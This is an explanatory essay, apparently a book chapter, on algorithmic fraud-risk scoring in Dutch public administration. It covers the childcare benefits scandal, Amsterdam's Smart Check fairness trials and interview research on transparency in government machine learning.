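In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using a learned model to score applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. For the highest-scoring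 ones, they suspended the family's payments and sent the application to an official, who received no information about why the score was high.

One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because lacking Dutch citizenship contributed to a higher score. Officials also acted on similar suspicions without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

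A high score did so much damage because of how the office treated the people it investigated. The office could demand that a family repay everything it had received if a signature was missing from a childcare contract. If officials labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, they automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

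Suppose officials apply that label to two families over the same missing signature, and each family has spent €8,000 on childcare. Benefits covered up to 96% of the costs for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. For reasons unrelated to the model, the poorer family must repay €7,680 at once, while the richer one owes €2,664 and can still ask to pay in instalments.

The authorities also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them a reason to accuse people whether or not the accusations were correct.

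Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. The official could have told them which document was missing, though not why the model had picked them. Parents did not know that a model had selected them. European data protection law gave them little help because, as Amnesty points out, the right to information about an algorithm's logic covered only fully automated decisions. It therefore applied to families whose applications the system had approved, but not to those whose applications it had sent to an official. The later SCHUFA ruling, under which producing a score can itself count as a decision, may have narrowed that gap.

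The scandal became public in 2018, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority did not establish until July 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality. After a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that summer, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Investigators could tell that the model used citizenship without working out its weights, because citizenship was one of the inputs. But they needed access to the model's design, and the authorities had been unwilling to cooperate with oversight bodies.

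Amnesty calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal. The model added its own obstacle because it continued to adjust itself in use, so even a cooperative official might have been unable to say how much citizenship counted in a particular year.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department spent years trying to build a model without these faults. The model, Smart Check, would replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened.

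The city chose an explainable boosting machine, from the same family as the readable model that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. None of the 15 explicitly referred to gender or racial background, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies.

The model learned from past investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

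Being able to read the model did not settle whether it was fair. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original version.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

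The last row favours non-Dutch applicants and the others favour Dutch ones. The measures can conflict because investigators thought different proportions of the two groups' cases were worth pursuing. The table implies about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 in every 100 applicants from each group, it would have flagged 14 of the 40 blameless non-Dutch applicants but 14 of the 53 blameless Dutch ones. With proportions like these, no model that ever flags people wrongly can equalise all four measures. The proportions may differ because investigators were quicker to suspect people without Dutch citizenship, and the model could not reveal that.

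The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. It first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without affecting the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and overall it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

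However, the caseworkers had their own biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently people with only Dutch nationality more often than people with a foreign nationality.

To correct the model, Amsterdam changed how much each old case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and did the opposite among the rest. Most of the gap disappeared, but the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city then stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a staff member could.

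A pilot with real consequences, from June to August 2023, supported neither claim. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and now Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city shelved the model that November.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the cut-off was too low. This is unsurprising, since half the cases in the training data deserved investigation. The reversed bias is harder to explain, because even a readable model shows only how each fact changes a score, not how this summer's applicants differ from those of two years ago. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may also have played a part.

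During Amsterdam's pilot, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Battistoli doubted that any auditor could trace a language model's output and suggested that the only safeguard might be a parallel bureaucracy staffed by people. Amsterdam could have kept a very small one by having caseworkers screen a random sample of applications.

Much is known about this failure because Amsterdam was open about it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city immediately disclosed everything reporters requested, while other agencies had stonewalled for months or years. The city was confident at the time that its system was fair, which must have made openness easier.

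Rotterdam told the same reporters that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The reporters eventually tested the model themselves on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). In Amsterdam, privacy law required the city to run the reporters' tests itself and return only totals. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, so outsiders had to trust some of the figures.

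In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says people can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience fits this, since its tests before the pilot had been reassuring. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), a Dutch commission has called for data-driven fraud profiling to stop. A halt would return the work to caseworkers, and somebody would have to keep measuring their biases.

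### Models that staff will accept

Offices also choose readable models for reasons that have little to do with the public. Veale's *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) draws on interviews with a non-representative sample of 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries.

Modellers at two tax agencies said they could build neural networks but often chose simpler methods, because colleagues accepted a model more readily when someone could explain its logic. A contractor who scored gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime reduced the number of variables from 18,000 to 8. The contractor had agreed with the police beforehand on a target of about 75% accuracy and felt that this avoided a trade-off with transparency. But the model was a random forest, which combines the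 results of many decision trees, so the police could easily see which variables it used but not how it combined them.

The same tax agencies also withheld some information. One told its auditors what a model was meant to predict and for which kinds of business, but not why it had selected a particular one. The agency feared that auditors would otherwise investigate according to their own idea of the model. Their findings would then become training data, so any distortion could pass into the next version. Most of Veale's interviewees who worried about such distortions were anticipating them and had not seen them happen. Dutch benefits officials worked under a similar restriction. Whatever its purpose, this kind of restriction prevents staff from noticing that a case has been selected for a bad reason.

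A modeller at a regional police department said the department had very few reports of human trafficking until a tip led it to look into car washes. Its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. The predictions appeared to show where trafficking occurred, but they reflected where the police had chosen to look. The modeller found this distortion hard to explain to superiors.

Offices can also depend on practices that don't come with the software. In one national policing project, intelligence officers checked the model's crime maps against local knowledge, for example that a building at high risk of burglary had just had its locks changed. When other precincts adopted the model, they sometimes gave this job to people who were not fully qualified. An inspector who compared only the software would miss this difference.

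### When a model exposes an office's choices

Kleinberg and colleagues argued that building a model makes people spell out their choices, and both European cases support this. The Dutch authorities had to specify citizenship as an input, and Amsterdam had to set a cut-off and decide which kind of error to equalise. But written choices are easier to challenge only if outsiders can see them. The citizenship input existed for seven years before a regulator established how it was being used.

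Choices that reach a model through its training data are harder to recognise. An investigator's past suspicion is recorded as a label, and the model learns from such labels how to score an applicant's risk. Someone reading an interpretable model may see that working at a car wash raises the score, but not that the police had hardly investigated any other workplaces.

Inspecting the model also won't reveal choices about how to use it. The Dutch office's €3,000 threshold and its need to recover costs were not in the risk score, so someone who blamed only the algorithm would have missed them.

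Suppose the town trains a model on its clerks' old referrals. The model learns their habit of suspecting market traders, and the manager can tell a trader that the computer chose the claim. If the office then dismisses the clerks and keeps the model secret, it will hide the habit better than before and widen the responsibility gap. If it instead publishes the referral rates, lets an outsider test the model and has clerks screen a random sample of claims, the town may learn for the first time how much more often it investigates traders, and whether the fraud it finds justifies the difference.
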